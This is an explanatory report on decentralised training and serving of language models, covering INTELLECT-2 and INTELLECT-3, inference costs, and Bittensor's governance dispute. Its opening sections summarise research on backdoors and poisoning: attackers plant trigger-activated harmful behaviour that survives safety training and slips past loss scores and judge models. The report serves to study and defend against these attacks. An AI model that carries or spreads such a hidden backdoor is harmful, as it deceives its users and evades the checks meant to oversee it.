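In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a one-billion-weight chat model into four stages and gave an attacker the second. While the other participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, the attacker gradually blended in a harmful version of its stage that it had already prepared. This created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

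With the trigger, the share of safe responses to dangerous requests fell from 80% to 6%. The loss on ordinary finance conversations barely changed, so a score like Gauntlet's would not have revealed the attack. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of the dangerous requests. The attacker needed to know the original model and how the network had split it, but a participant in an open network could often find out both. *SENTINEL* might also miss such a gradual change. It was tested against attacks meant to disrupt training, but not against any that planted a backdoor.

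Reinforcement learning has a different weakness. A common method rewards an attempt for having the correct final answer and format, then reinforces every token in it. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploited this by submitting attempts that had correct answers but also contained unwanted content. They used four copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model, one of them malicious, and tested two defences. In the first, nodes rejected any attempt containing a token outside their own model's 50 most likely choices. In the second, a separate 14-billion-weight model judged each attempt.

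| What the attacker taught | Effect on honest models, without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of relevant answers | Failed | Models learned it, then unlearned it |
| To load the attacker's code library | In over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

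The phrase spread in only about 40 rounds of training. In a separate test, the judge also rejected a quarter of the good, honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted more honest solutions but missed 37% of the attempts with the irrelevant phrase, compared with 4% for the smaller judge. Blagoev and colleagues point out that their attackers did not try to fool the judge, and that a determined attacker might succeed.

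Defences look more promising when a network knows roughly what to look for. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies organisations that exchange adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. One poisoned node could make its neighbours' models refuse prompts containing a trigger, with a success rate of 48% to 63%. In the proposed defence, CHORUS, the recipients of each adapter test it separately and then vote on whether to accept it. This reduced the average success rate to 2.2% or less without anyone needing to know the trigger. But the attack in these tests always caused refusals, so the results are weaker evidence about backdoors that cause other behaviour.

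Even perfect verification of every computation would not detect poisoned training data. If the official data is poisoned, Verde will still confirm that every trainer processed it correctly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of bad examples rather than a fixed share of the data. It also warns that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviours planted during pre-training survived later fine-tuning. Poisoning is a danger for any model trained on web text, including those from large companies.

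An open network gives attackers another way to plant a backdoor in a model. A participant who supplied one of the about 17 updates accepted in each round of Covenant-72B would have done about 6% of the training, equivalent to about 65 billion tokens. Gauntlet lets participants train on their own text as well as the assigned text. Averaging would dilute a poisoned update, but the LossScore would probably not expose it, because the validator's random text is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger. The simulations in the Gauntlet paper test whether the system rewards extra work and penalises participants who have fallen behind, but they don't test for backdoors.

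### Who chooses the validators

Each of these methods gives someone the job of judging the others. On Bittensor, validators must put up a stake, an amount of the network's tokens that they can lose for dishonest behaviour, and the blockchain has a procedure for combining their scores. But in the first Gauntlet run, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the official checkpoints and the list of accepted participants. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and say that later versions could share out both tasks. Under that rule, anyone who acquires the largest stake decides whose work enters the model. The validator also computes the LossScores, so participants have to trust that it tests everyone on the same kind of text.

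In INTELLECT-2, strangers generated the attempts, but the validators and the machines that updated the model belonged to a trusted group that Prime Intellect set up. A central program invited contributors and assigned them tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this program was a potential single point of failure and plan to replace it. A survey by Wang and colleagues lists "Centralized Server" as Prime Intellect's security guarantee.

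Verde requires less trust in the referee, because the client can take that role and has to repeat only one operation. Arun and colleagues suggest that a program on a blockchain could also do the job, giving a whole network the same referee. They have not built one yet, and Ethereum, the blockchain they have in mind, has no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that neural networks use.

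## Running the model during and after training

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the simplest picture of the separation claim, in which one group trains a model and then another group runs it. The model learns from its own attempts at problems, so somebody has to run it thousands of times between one version and the next. The INTELLECT-2 contributors, whose work TOPLOC checked, trained the model by running it.

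### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Jaghouar and colleagues trained INTELLECT-2 by repeating the following round:

1. The trainer, a group of machines that holds the master copy of the model, publishes the current weights.
2. Workers download them and generate 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, mostly in mathematics and otherwise in programming.
3. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is correct or the code passes every test, and 0 if not.
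4. The trainer compares the attempts at each problem. In the simplest version, an attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score for that problem.
5. The trainer adjusts the weights so that tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from the others less likely. This produces the next version.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. INTELLECT-2 discarded these groups and had the workers generate more until it had a full batch. Partly for this reason, generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights, or roughly 80% of the total.

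In the synchronous form of the method, the workers stand idle during each update. In the asynchronous form, they carry on with the version they have, so the trainer receives attempts from a slightly outdated model. An old attempt may contain tokens that the current model would choose more or less often. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, correct for this by multiplying each token's influence by

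probability under the current model ÷ probability when the worker generated it

A token whose probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.36 gets a weight of 1.2, the ratio of the new probability to the old. If the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, the trainer ignores the token.

Training on slightly outdated attempts seems harmless. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on attempts made with weights up to four versions old, and its scores rose as quickly as with synchronous training. Allowing this delay is very useful when training over the internet, because workers can download new weights while the trainer processes earlier attempts.

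### INTELLECT-2: open workers and a central trainer

Outsiders could join INTELLECT-2 only as workers, one of its three main roles. Prime Intellect's trusted group supplied the validators and the trainer, and the company distributed the weights through its own relay servers. It considered letting workers pass the weights to one another, but this would have revealed their internet addresses to possible attackers.

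Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked attempts had come back, and each update took about 21 minutes. A batch was therefore ready about two updates after the trainer published the weights that produced it, which is why the run trained on attempts from two versions back.

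Workers could use consumer graphics cards, as Jaghouar and colleagues say, but a single card with 24 gigabytes of memory would not have been enough, because the model's weights alone would fill almost three such cards. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or pseudonym. If that list is even roughly complete, the 800 or more nodes had far fewer than 800 owners.

The workers had very little say in what they ran, but they were responsible for running the tests on the model's code and reporting the scores. The validators checked the generated text thoroughly, but the score check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe only tests whether the scores fall within a plausible range. A worker who reported a wrong answer as correct might have passed this check.

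The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from, QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
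| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is about two thirds of one problem. The comparison has no margins of error, and the two models received different prompts, since INTELLECT-2's also included an instruction to think for 10,000 tokens. The gains could easily be noise. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to get large general improvements from a model that had already had so much of this training, and they suggest using a better base model or better data.

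The run also aimed to let users set how long the model thinks. Each attempt lost 0.0003 points for every token above or below a target length, so one that was 1,000 tokens off lost 0.3 points. The model didn't learn to keep to the target in the two weeks available. However, its scores on the training problems rose significantly, so the system worked for training on strangers' machines. The run is much weaker evidence that such a network can produce a better model than those already available.

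### INTELLECT-3: the same method in one cluster

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 processors with very fast connections. The model has 106 billion weights and started from a base model by Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Reinforcement learning used 60 machines with eight processors each. Sixteen of these machines updated the weights and 44 generated attempts, so even without outside contributors, almost three quarters of the machines were running the model rather than updating it.

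The fast connections let the workers switch to a new version of the model partway through an attempt. They paused, loaded the new weights and continued generating, so one answer could come from several versions. The trainer discarded attempts that involved more than eight versions. Each round took about 25 minutes, and Senghaas and colleagues found that rounds took more than twice as long without this switching.

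At 16 bits per weight, INTELLECT-3 takes up 212 gigabytes. At the speed of INTELLECT-2's relay servers, sending it out would have taken about 48 minutes, or nearly two rounds, so workers could have received only every second version. Training would probably still have worked, given the limit of eight versions, but more slowly. The model's size would also have excluded most people with consumer hardware, unless several of them shared one copy.

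INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 84.6 and 61.5 for Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but they don't show that central training works better, because INTELLECT-3 started from a less finished model and also learned from a large collection of worked examples before reinforcement learning began.

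In both runs, every worker needed a complete copy of the weights. This hardly mattered commercially for INTELLECT-2, because QwQ-32B was already public and Prime Intellect published the result. To keep its weights unextractable, a network would have to generate every attempt with a model split among its participants. The speed of such a model therefore affects both training and the service customers receive.

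### The delay for each token

After training, there are three main ways to offer the model. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to run. A network can keep the weights divided among its participants, so that customers can use the model only through the network. Or a company can host the model on machines it controls and sell access.

Splitting a language model across machines on the internet makes it slow because the model has to finish each token before starting the next, and each token has to pass through every layer in order. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal to an internet standards body, describes a further problem when a machine leaves. Each machine stores intermediate results from all the earlier tokens of a conversation, so its replacement has to obtain those results or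 calculate them again while the customer waits.

Petals, the volunteer network that first showed the approach in 2022, produced about one token per second with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. By mid-2026 the technique had improved considerably. Delphi Digital (2026), a research firm for investors in cryptocurrency, reports two demonstrations by a project named c0mpute:

| Model | Weights | Machines | Tokens per second |
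|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | Seven workstation graphics cards in six US states | About 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | Three consumer graphics cards | About 40 |

The messages themselves are small. GLM-5.2 has a width of 6,144, according to the cloud company Vultr, so at 16 bits per number each machine sends about 98,000 bits per token. A connection of 100 megabits per second needs one millisecond for that. Most of the delay comes from distance. Round trips between the machines took between 22 and 75 milliseconds, so a one-way trip took perhaps 25. Every token makes six trips to get from the first machine to the seventh, and a seventh trip back to the start:

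7 × 25 milliseconds = 175 milliseconds per token

That would limit the network to fewer than six tokens per second, even if the processors took no time at all.

Projects get round this limit with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The network keeps the guesses up to the first mistake. To reach 30 tokens per second with passes of 175 milliseconds, it has to produce an average of just over five tokens per pass. More guesses are correct when the text is predictable, so a demonstration on predictable text can be much faster than ordinary use.

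At thirty tokens per second, c0mpute's demonstration is faster than most people read, so it would be fine for a chat. It is less suitable for models that reason at length. The longest attempts in INTELLECT-3's training ran to 65,536 tokens, which would take 36 minutes at that rate. The best central services are far faster. vLLM is a popular open-source program for serving models, and its developers report 230 tokens per second for each user of DeepSeek V3.2. They say this is more than four times what most providers achieve with the same model, which would make most providers less than twice as fast as c0mpute's demonstration.

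The demonstration is still weak evidence. Its organisers published machine addresses, delays and output records that outsiders can check, but Delphi Digital notes that the software was only days old and that nobody independent had tested it with many users at once.

Many projects that advertise decentralised inference avoid the delay by putting a complete model on each machine. Darkbloom, for example, pays owners of Apple computers to run whole models for other people, and had about 250 machines online at its peak. This works well for models that fit on one computer, but it gives every machine a full copy of the weights, which only an enclave or something similar could then protect.

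### Why central serving is cheaper

Serving more customers at once on a machine lowers the cost per token more than it slows the service each customer receives. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic, but it can use the same read for many customers. Suppose that reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and each customer's arithmetic adds 0.1 milliseconds. With one customer, the machine produces about 50 tokens per second. With 100 customers, it produces 100 tokens every 30 milliseconds, or about 3,300 per second. The cost per token falls by a factor of 67, while each customer still receives about 33 tokens per second.

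Large providers put a lot of effort into running models efficiently. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing both the weights and the stored results of each conversation, so that more requests fit on the same hardware. Fast connections between processors also reduce costs. The cloud company GMI Cloud estimates that serving GLM-5.1, which has 744 billion weights, costs $0.43 per million tokens on ordinary machines with B200 processors and $0.20 on a rack that closely connects 72 processors of the same generation. These are a vendor's figures and assume that the machines are never idle, but they give a rough idea of the savings from close connections, which machines in six different states can't have.

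The seven cards in c0mpute's demonstration produce 30 tokens per second, or 108,000 an hour, for a single customer. Doubleword, a hosting company, charges $4.40 per million output tokens for the newer GLM-5.3. At that price the cards would earn 48 cents an hour together, or about 7 cents each. If prompts were eight times as long as the answers, Doubleword's charge for processing them would raise this to 24 cents each, still far below Cruz's figure of $1.25 an hour for renting a single A100.

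People with idle graphics cards might accept low pay, because they have already bought the hardware. A network could also handle many conversations at once, so that each machine works on one while data for the others is in transit. To compete, it would have to do this well with machines that may leave at any moment.

Customers who can wait, including those generating attempts for reinforcement learning, are a more promising market for a slow network. But central providers already offer them a discount. Doubleword charges $4.40 per million output tokens for immediate answers and $2.20 for overnight-style batch jobs, so a slow network has to charge less than $2.20 to compete.

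Data centres' ability to serve models more cheaply is a particular danger to a network that wants to pay its trainers. Suppose that serving a model costs a data centre $0.40 per million tokens and a scattered network $0.60, and that the network adds $0.20 to pay the people who trained it, for a total price of $0.80. If the model's weights leak, a data centre can offer the same model for $0.60, make a profit of $0.20 and pay the trainers nothing. The network would lose most of its customers even if its serving costs matched the data centre's, because only the network has to recover the cost of training.

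Even a network whose weights stay secret has to compete with free models. GLM-5.2's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, so any hosting company can offer it without paying for its training. No network that has trained a split model has yet come close to producing one that customers would pay extra for.

Delphi Digital's main argument for decentralised inference is that if governments or companies withdraw a model, people can still reach it through a network with no central operator. It treats cheaper tokens and privacy as secondary. Continued access is a plausible reason to accept a slower service, although it appeals mainly to people who expect to lose access elsewhere. Those people also have to trust the network with their prompts. Every machine in a split model handles activations, and Delphi Digital cites a 2025 study that reconstructed prompts from activations with more than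 90% accuracy.

### Prime Intellect becomes a host

Prime Intellect's business has moved in the same direction as these costs. In May 2025, the company presented INTELLECT-2 as evidence that reinforcement learning suits computing scattered around the world. By late 2026, its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, advertised "Open models running on Prime's GPUs", dedicated clusters and a service for training custom models. The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* describes the company as one of many "neoclouds", which rent out AI processors, and reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in July.

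Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, puts the company's revenue at more than $100 million a year and its customers at over 6,000. The revenue includes processor rental and other services, so it doesn't show how much hosted inference earns. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a company project in which some 2,000 AI agents rewrote a program over two weeks, using more than 200 billion tokens from Prime Intellect's hosted copy of GLM-5.3. Dolphin, one of the larger decentralised inference networks, had generated about 3.2 billion tokens in total by mid-2026, by its own count. The 200 billion probably includes text the agents read as well as text they wrote, but the difference is still very large.

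Prime Intellect had more experience than almost anyone of running models on strangers' machines, yet it chose to build its main products on hardware that it manages itself. One company's choice doesn't prove that decentralised serving can't be profitable. Prime Intellect may have found more demand for ordinary cloud services, and it still publishes its training software for others to use.

### Who runs the model, and who decides on access

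The three ways of offering a model divide up the work differently:

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who runs the model | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights, such as GLM-5.2 | The developer | Anyone with enough hardware | Nobody, once the weights are out |
| A network that alone can run the model, as Long proposes | The participants | The participants | Whoever sets the rules for credentials |
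| A hosted service, such as Prime Intellect's | The host, a customer or an outside developer | The host | The host |

Training and running a model are most clearly done by different parties when the weights are public. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, and Prime Intellect runs it for its own customers. This separation comes entirely from publishing the weights and doesn't need decentralised training, since Z.ai is a single company. Covenant-72B would be just as easy for others to run if Covenant AI had trained it in one data centre.

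Long's scheme makes the boldest claim about separation, but the participants who hold the model's stages both train it and then serve it. Customers can use the model without holding any weights, as they can with an ordinary hosted service. Unlike with a hosted service, no single seller could shut a customer out, because in Pluralis's design anyone can buy a credential from a contributor. However, whoever can change the rules for issuing or accepting credentials could still exclude customers.

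A company that hosts a model can easily refuse a customer by closing their account. This matters less if the weights are also public. A customer whom Prime Intellect turned away could still use GLM-5.2 through another host or run it on rented machines. A customer with a custom model may not have that option. Prime Intellect tells customers on its home page that "The model is yours", but according to Sacra, another research firm for investors, the company manages the training machines, the generation of attempts and the distribution of new weights. If customers can't take a copy of the finished weights elsewhere, only Prime Intellect can run the model they own.

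## Finding out who controls a network

Just as owning a model doesn't guarantee being able to run it, taking part in a network doesn't guarantee any say in it. The claim that nobody controls a network is hard to check as it stands, because control consists of several powers that different people may hold. It is easier to look for them one at a time:

1. Who can change the software? Look for the keys that authorise an upgrade, the number of signatures it needs, and the accounts that can publish new versions of the code. Then check whether participants can refuse a new version and carry on with the old one.
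2. Who sets the recipe and the data? A technical report usually makes this clear. Changes during a run are more revealing than the original choices, because they show who could act without asking anybody.
3. Who picks the validators? Find the rule for becoming one, and count how many validators' scores affect the result. If money buys the position, find out who has the most.
4. Who pays or withholds rewards? Get the formula, then look for people who can rewrite it and for anyone rich enough to shift the numbers that go into it.
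5. Whose servers does everything pass through? Follow one contribution from a participant's machine to the finished model and list every service it needs on the way. Past outages often reveal services that the organisers didn't mention.
6. Who can halt the system? The best evidence is an earlier halt: who ordered it, how quickly it took effect, and whether anyone could have restarted the system without them.

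The software is the best place to start, because someone who can replace it can usually take over the other powers too. A record of someone using a power is better evidence than a key that would let them use it, and both are better than the organisers' own description, including any promises or denials.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant-72B relied on, hosts many separate projects called subnets. Each has an owner, miners who do the work and validators who score it. The network pays all three in newly issued tokens, known as emissions. Its main token is TAO, and each subnet has its own alpha token, which people buy with TAO. Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar (subnet 3), which trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, for computing power; and Grail, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

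On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor had attracted people by promising that no single entity controlled it, and added, "That promise is a lie." The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that he blamed Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder also known as Const. Steeves responded the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

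| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions"; he sold some of his alpha, which affects emissions as any sale does | The payment formula did work this way |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power | The answer confirms that he could overrule the owner |
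| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure | "Not even sure what this one means" | None reported |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He admits the sales, but a ledger can't show his motive |
| He controls the three people who approve upgrades | None reported | Three keys do control upgrades; nobody has shown that he directs their holders |

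The dispute over emissions depends on how Bittensor calculated them. According to Bittensor's developer documentation from February 2026, a subnet's share had depended since December 2025 on the net flow of TAO into it. Suppose people put 100 TAO into a subnet and take out 80, so the net inflow is 20. If a large holder then sells alpha worth 30 TAO, the net flow becomes negative and the subnet's share shrinks. Steeves could therefore reduce Covenant's payments by selling alpha, without any special access. He was right that every holder could do the same, but few had as much to sell. One subnet owner who defended him said the sale was about 5% of Steeves's holdings.

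Miners on subnet 3 were also earning little or nothing before the quarrel became public. On 1 April, *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, an article in The TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor for its enthusiasts, reported that the subnet was destroying almost all of its miners' rewards. This fits Steeves's explanation that he sold because the subnets weren't running, and fits poorly with the idea that he cut off the pay of people who were training a model.

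### The three keys

Dare's broader complaint, that Bittensor's governance is centralised, has much better support. According to *Governance*, a mid-2026 page of the network's documentation, every upgrade and protocol change goes through a privileged command called sudo. Using it requires any two of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. The keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, are developers the foundation appointed early in the network's history. Bittensor's developer documentation describes the project as "operationally centralized" and full decentralisation as a goal.

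Bittensor's formal checks have weakened. According to its 2025 documentation, an attacker would have needed a member of the Triumvirate and a majority in an elected senate to pass a proposal. The developers have since removed the senate from the software, and Bittensor now states, "There is no on-chain voting today."

An upgrade to the chain can change who owns a subnet. Bittensor's source code includes a short program, *migrate_transfer_ownership_to_foundation.rs*, that runs as part of an upgrade and makes the foundation the owner of subnets 1 and 11. The code includes no reason for the transfer, and the previous owners may have agreed to it. But the program shows that the holders of the upgrade keys can replace a subnet's owner.

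The same keys can change the payment formula. By July 2026, seven months after linking emissions to flows of TAO, the developers had linked them to prices instead. They also added a way to block emissions to particular subnets, which went live on 26 May, less than seven weeks after Steeves had denied being able to suspend emissions. That may well have been true in April, but the people with the keys could create the power whenever they wanted. The TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor's Governance Evolution Matters* reports that Steeves set out the criteria for blocking a subnet, one of which covered subnets that destroy all their miners' rewards and have no plan to bring miners online. Travis Millott, a commentator on the network, thought the criteria sensible but worried about the concentration of power.

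Whether Steeves personally controls the Triumvirate is harder to establish. The TAO Daily reported that he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February, but in May he was still presenting its plans and announcing protocol changes. This is good evidence of influence, but to prove control, someone would have to show that two of the keys are his or that their holders follow his orders. Dare also alleged that Steeves deployed changes without process or consensus. A list of sudo transactions, with the signatures on each and any prior discussion, would help test this, but neither The Block nor The TAO Daily reports that Dare produced one.

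### The token sale and the price fall

Dare was also criticised. According to The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, he sold his subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. The ledger shows two main transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. Many in the community called this a rug pull, in which the founder of a crypto project cashes out and abandons the other investors. Some also thought Dare ungrateful. The subnet owner who defended Steeves said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, found developers, provided start-up money, and given Dare the key to Templar for free.

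TAO fell almost 16% within two hours, from $338 to $285, and was down to about $262 by the next day. The subnets' tokens lost about $300 million in total value. How much of this the sale caused is unclear. Dare exchanged subnet tokens for TAO, which lowers the price of the subnet tokens but not of TAO. He would directly lower TAO's price only by then selling it for dollars. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* describes him as having done that, while The TAO Daily describes a wallet that still held about 37,000 TAO. The announcement alone could have scared off investors.

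The sale gives Dare's former investors reason to distrust him, but it is not evidence about who holds the upgrade keys. Steeves also could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how people saw the network.

### Teutonic and the trillion-parameter run

Four days after Covenant AI left, Steeves relaunched subnet 3 as Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, sees the subnets' quick recovery as evidence for decentralisation, since community miners could restart all three from public code. That is a fair point, because many ordinary projects would have ended after losing their main developer. However, subnet 3's recovery was led by Steeves, the co-founder whose power Dare had complained about.

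That power had limits. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that Dare still had the owner key, and that Steeves asked people not to buy the subnet's token while Dare could drain the pool of money behind it. An upgrade could presumably have transferred ownership, as with subnets 1 and 11, but Steeves either couldn't arrange one quickly or chose not to.

Steeves also changed how the subnet trains models. Covenant AI's miners had worked together on a single update in each round, whereas Teutonic's miners compete to improve the current best model, the "king". Each miner copies the king and trains the copy with whatever hardware, method and text they choose. Validators then test the king and the challenger on the same passages. The challenger becomes the new king only if its average loss is lower by more than 0.0015, with 99.9% confidence. At first the king's owner received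 all the subnet's emissions.

Steeves soon promised a much larger model than Covenant-72B. "We are going to train 1 Trillion", he wrote, meaning a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz gave mid-to-late May as the date. The competition that followed ran from 2 June to 10 August and produced Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of the promised number. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, lists 2,163 duels and 203 new kings. At the 99.9% confidence level, chance alone should account for only about two of the new kings. The next model, Teutonic-II, has 110 billion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting version with random parameters.

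Teutonic-I is still impressive for its size. It averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many weights. On MMLU, it scored 75.3 and Covenant-72B scored 67.1. But miners could use any text they liked, and dendriteholdings neither names the 12 datasets behind the competition nor reports a check for test questions in the training data. Some of the lead may come from miners who trained on questions similar to those in the tests. The results also aren't evidence for pooled training, because each improvement came from one miner working separately.

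Control over the recipe is more dispersed in Teutonic than in Covenant-72B, but Teutonic's organisers fixed the model's design and could adjust the mix of text used in the test. Miners earn money only by doing better on that mix, so whoever adjusts it can steer the model without giving miners instructions. Steeves is first author on Teutonic's technical report.

### Plans to share out control

After the dispute, Steeves proposed that ownership of a subnet should depend on how many tokens a team commits to lock up. This scheme, called Conviction, would give investors warning before an owner could sell and let another team take over the subnet. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reported in late May that it was live, but The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* explains that takeovers would begin only after a separate sudo transaction. The planned threshold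 for a takeover was 10%, but by August it was 18%, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. The scheme can take a subnet away from its owner, but the people with the upgrade keys decide how difficult that is.

A larger reform would add a second body to check the Triumvirate. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, in its version of 3 August 2026, sets out the steps:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
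2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must agree.
3. A group of up to 32 people then has between one and two days to object. Half the seats go to the owners of the most valuable subnets and half to the validators with the largest stakes.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the group votes against it.

With all 32 seats filled, stopping a change would take 17 votes within two days at most. Seat-holders who don't vote in effect support the change. The Triumvirate would also have to approve any change to its own membership, since that counts as a privileged operation. In the February version of the plan, the validators and the subnet owners could each have replaced one of its members every six months. Miners, who supply the computing, get no seats as miners in either version.

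Even this modest check was not yet in force in August. Steeves had promised chain governance for the summer, but the list of releases, which runs to October 2026, has no entry for it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that a new organisation, Latent 11, took over Bittensor's code repositories in April. Whoever maintains them can shape the next upgrade, though the Triumvirate still has to approve it.

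### The halt of July 2024

A theft on Bittensor also tested the sixth power. On 2 July 2024 a thief began emptying users' wallets, and eventually took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline. The theft began at 7:06 p.m. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had put the validators that run the blockchain behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The chain was still down about 35 hours later.

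The foundation stopped the chain in only 15 minutes and nobody else restarted it, which is strong evidence that the foundation can shut it down. It had a good reason to do so, but it could also use a firewall to stop the chain for a bad reason.

The conditions that made the halt possible had not changed much two years later. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* describes a system called proof of authority, in which only validators on an approved list can add blocks of transactions to the chain. These validators are separate from the ones that score miners' work. A block becomes final when more than two thirds of the approved validators, by voting weight, agree, so anyone who controls a third can stop the chain from finalising anything. In February 2026 the foundation planned to spread this job among several organisations within six months, according to The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty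 Search*, but proof of authority was still in use in August.

The switch stops the blockchain but not the miners' computers. According to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, participants in Covenant-72B used the chain to publish the location of their storage and a key for reading it. If the chain had halted, newcomers couldn't have registered and nobody would have earned anything. Participants who already had one another's details could perhaps have kept exchanging files, though many would probably have left once the pay stopped.

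The theft also shows that there are several ways to change a network's software. The thief uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public library where programmers download code. For a week in May, it stole the keys of people who installed it. The three upgrade keys offered no protection, because the thief changed the software on users' machines rather than on the chain.

### Services that everyone depends on

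Covenant-72B's participants exchanged all their updates through Cloudflare's storage, so Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts. It did not control what the model learned. Dependence on a supplier is much less serious when the network can replace that supplier. Other companies sell similar storage, so the organisers could probably have moved within days or weeks.

A server that the organisers run can be harder to replace, because its software and records may exist nowhere else. CrowdGPT's server failed in December 2026 when the number of users surged. Adding participants to a network that sends everything through one server does not protect it from this kind of failure, and may cause it.

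Psyche, the network on which Nous Research trained Consilience, replaces the central server with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls this program the coordinator. It runs on Solana, a blockchain that many other projects use, and takes each stretch of training through the following steps:

1. It waits until enough participants have connected.
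2. It gives them time to download the current model, either from Hugging Face or from one another.
3. It publishes a random number that determines which text each participant trains on and which participants act as witnesses.
4. The participants train and exchange their results directly. The witnesses report to the coordinator on who has done their share.
5. After a set number of steps, some participants save the model and the cycle starts again. This also happens early if too many people leave or too few witnesses report.

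Nobody can pick the witnesses or quietly favour one participant if the random number is fair and the contract stays the same. The contract is a program on Solana, and a program's author can either keep a key that allows later changes or give up that key permanently. Anyone assessing Psyche should find out whether such a key exists and who has it.

The contract also leaves most of the important decisions to people. Nous Research chose Consilience's size, design and training data, and planned to begin with a test network open only to approved participants. Witnesses can confirm that a result arrived, but Nous Research says a practical way to verify the work itself is "still an open problem". The company promises models "that aren't controlled by any single entity". Its coordinator does prevent any one company from controlling the day-to-day operation of a training run, but Nous Research still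 chose what to train.

### Votes in proportion to computing

Long's plan goes further, because the shares contributors earn would also give them a say in the model itself. Long calls this "fractional governance" and expects it to make power less concentrated than it is today.

Whether that is right depends on the size of the network compared with the largest owner of chips. Someone who brings x chips to a network that already has N gets this share of the votes:

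x ÷ (N + x)

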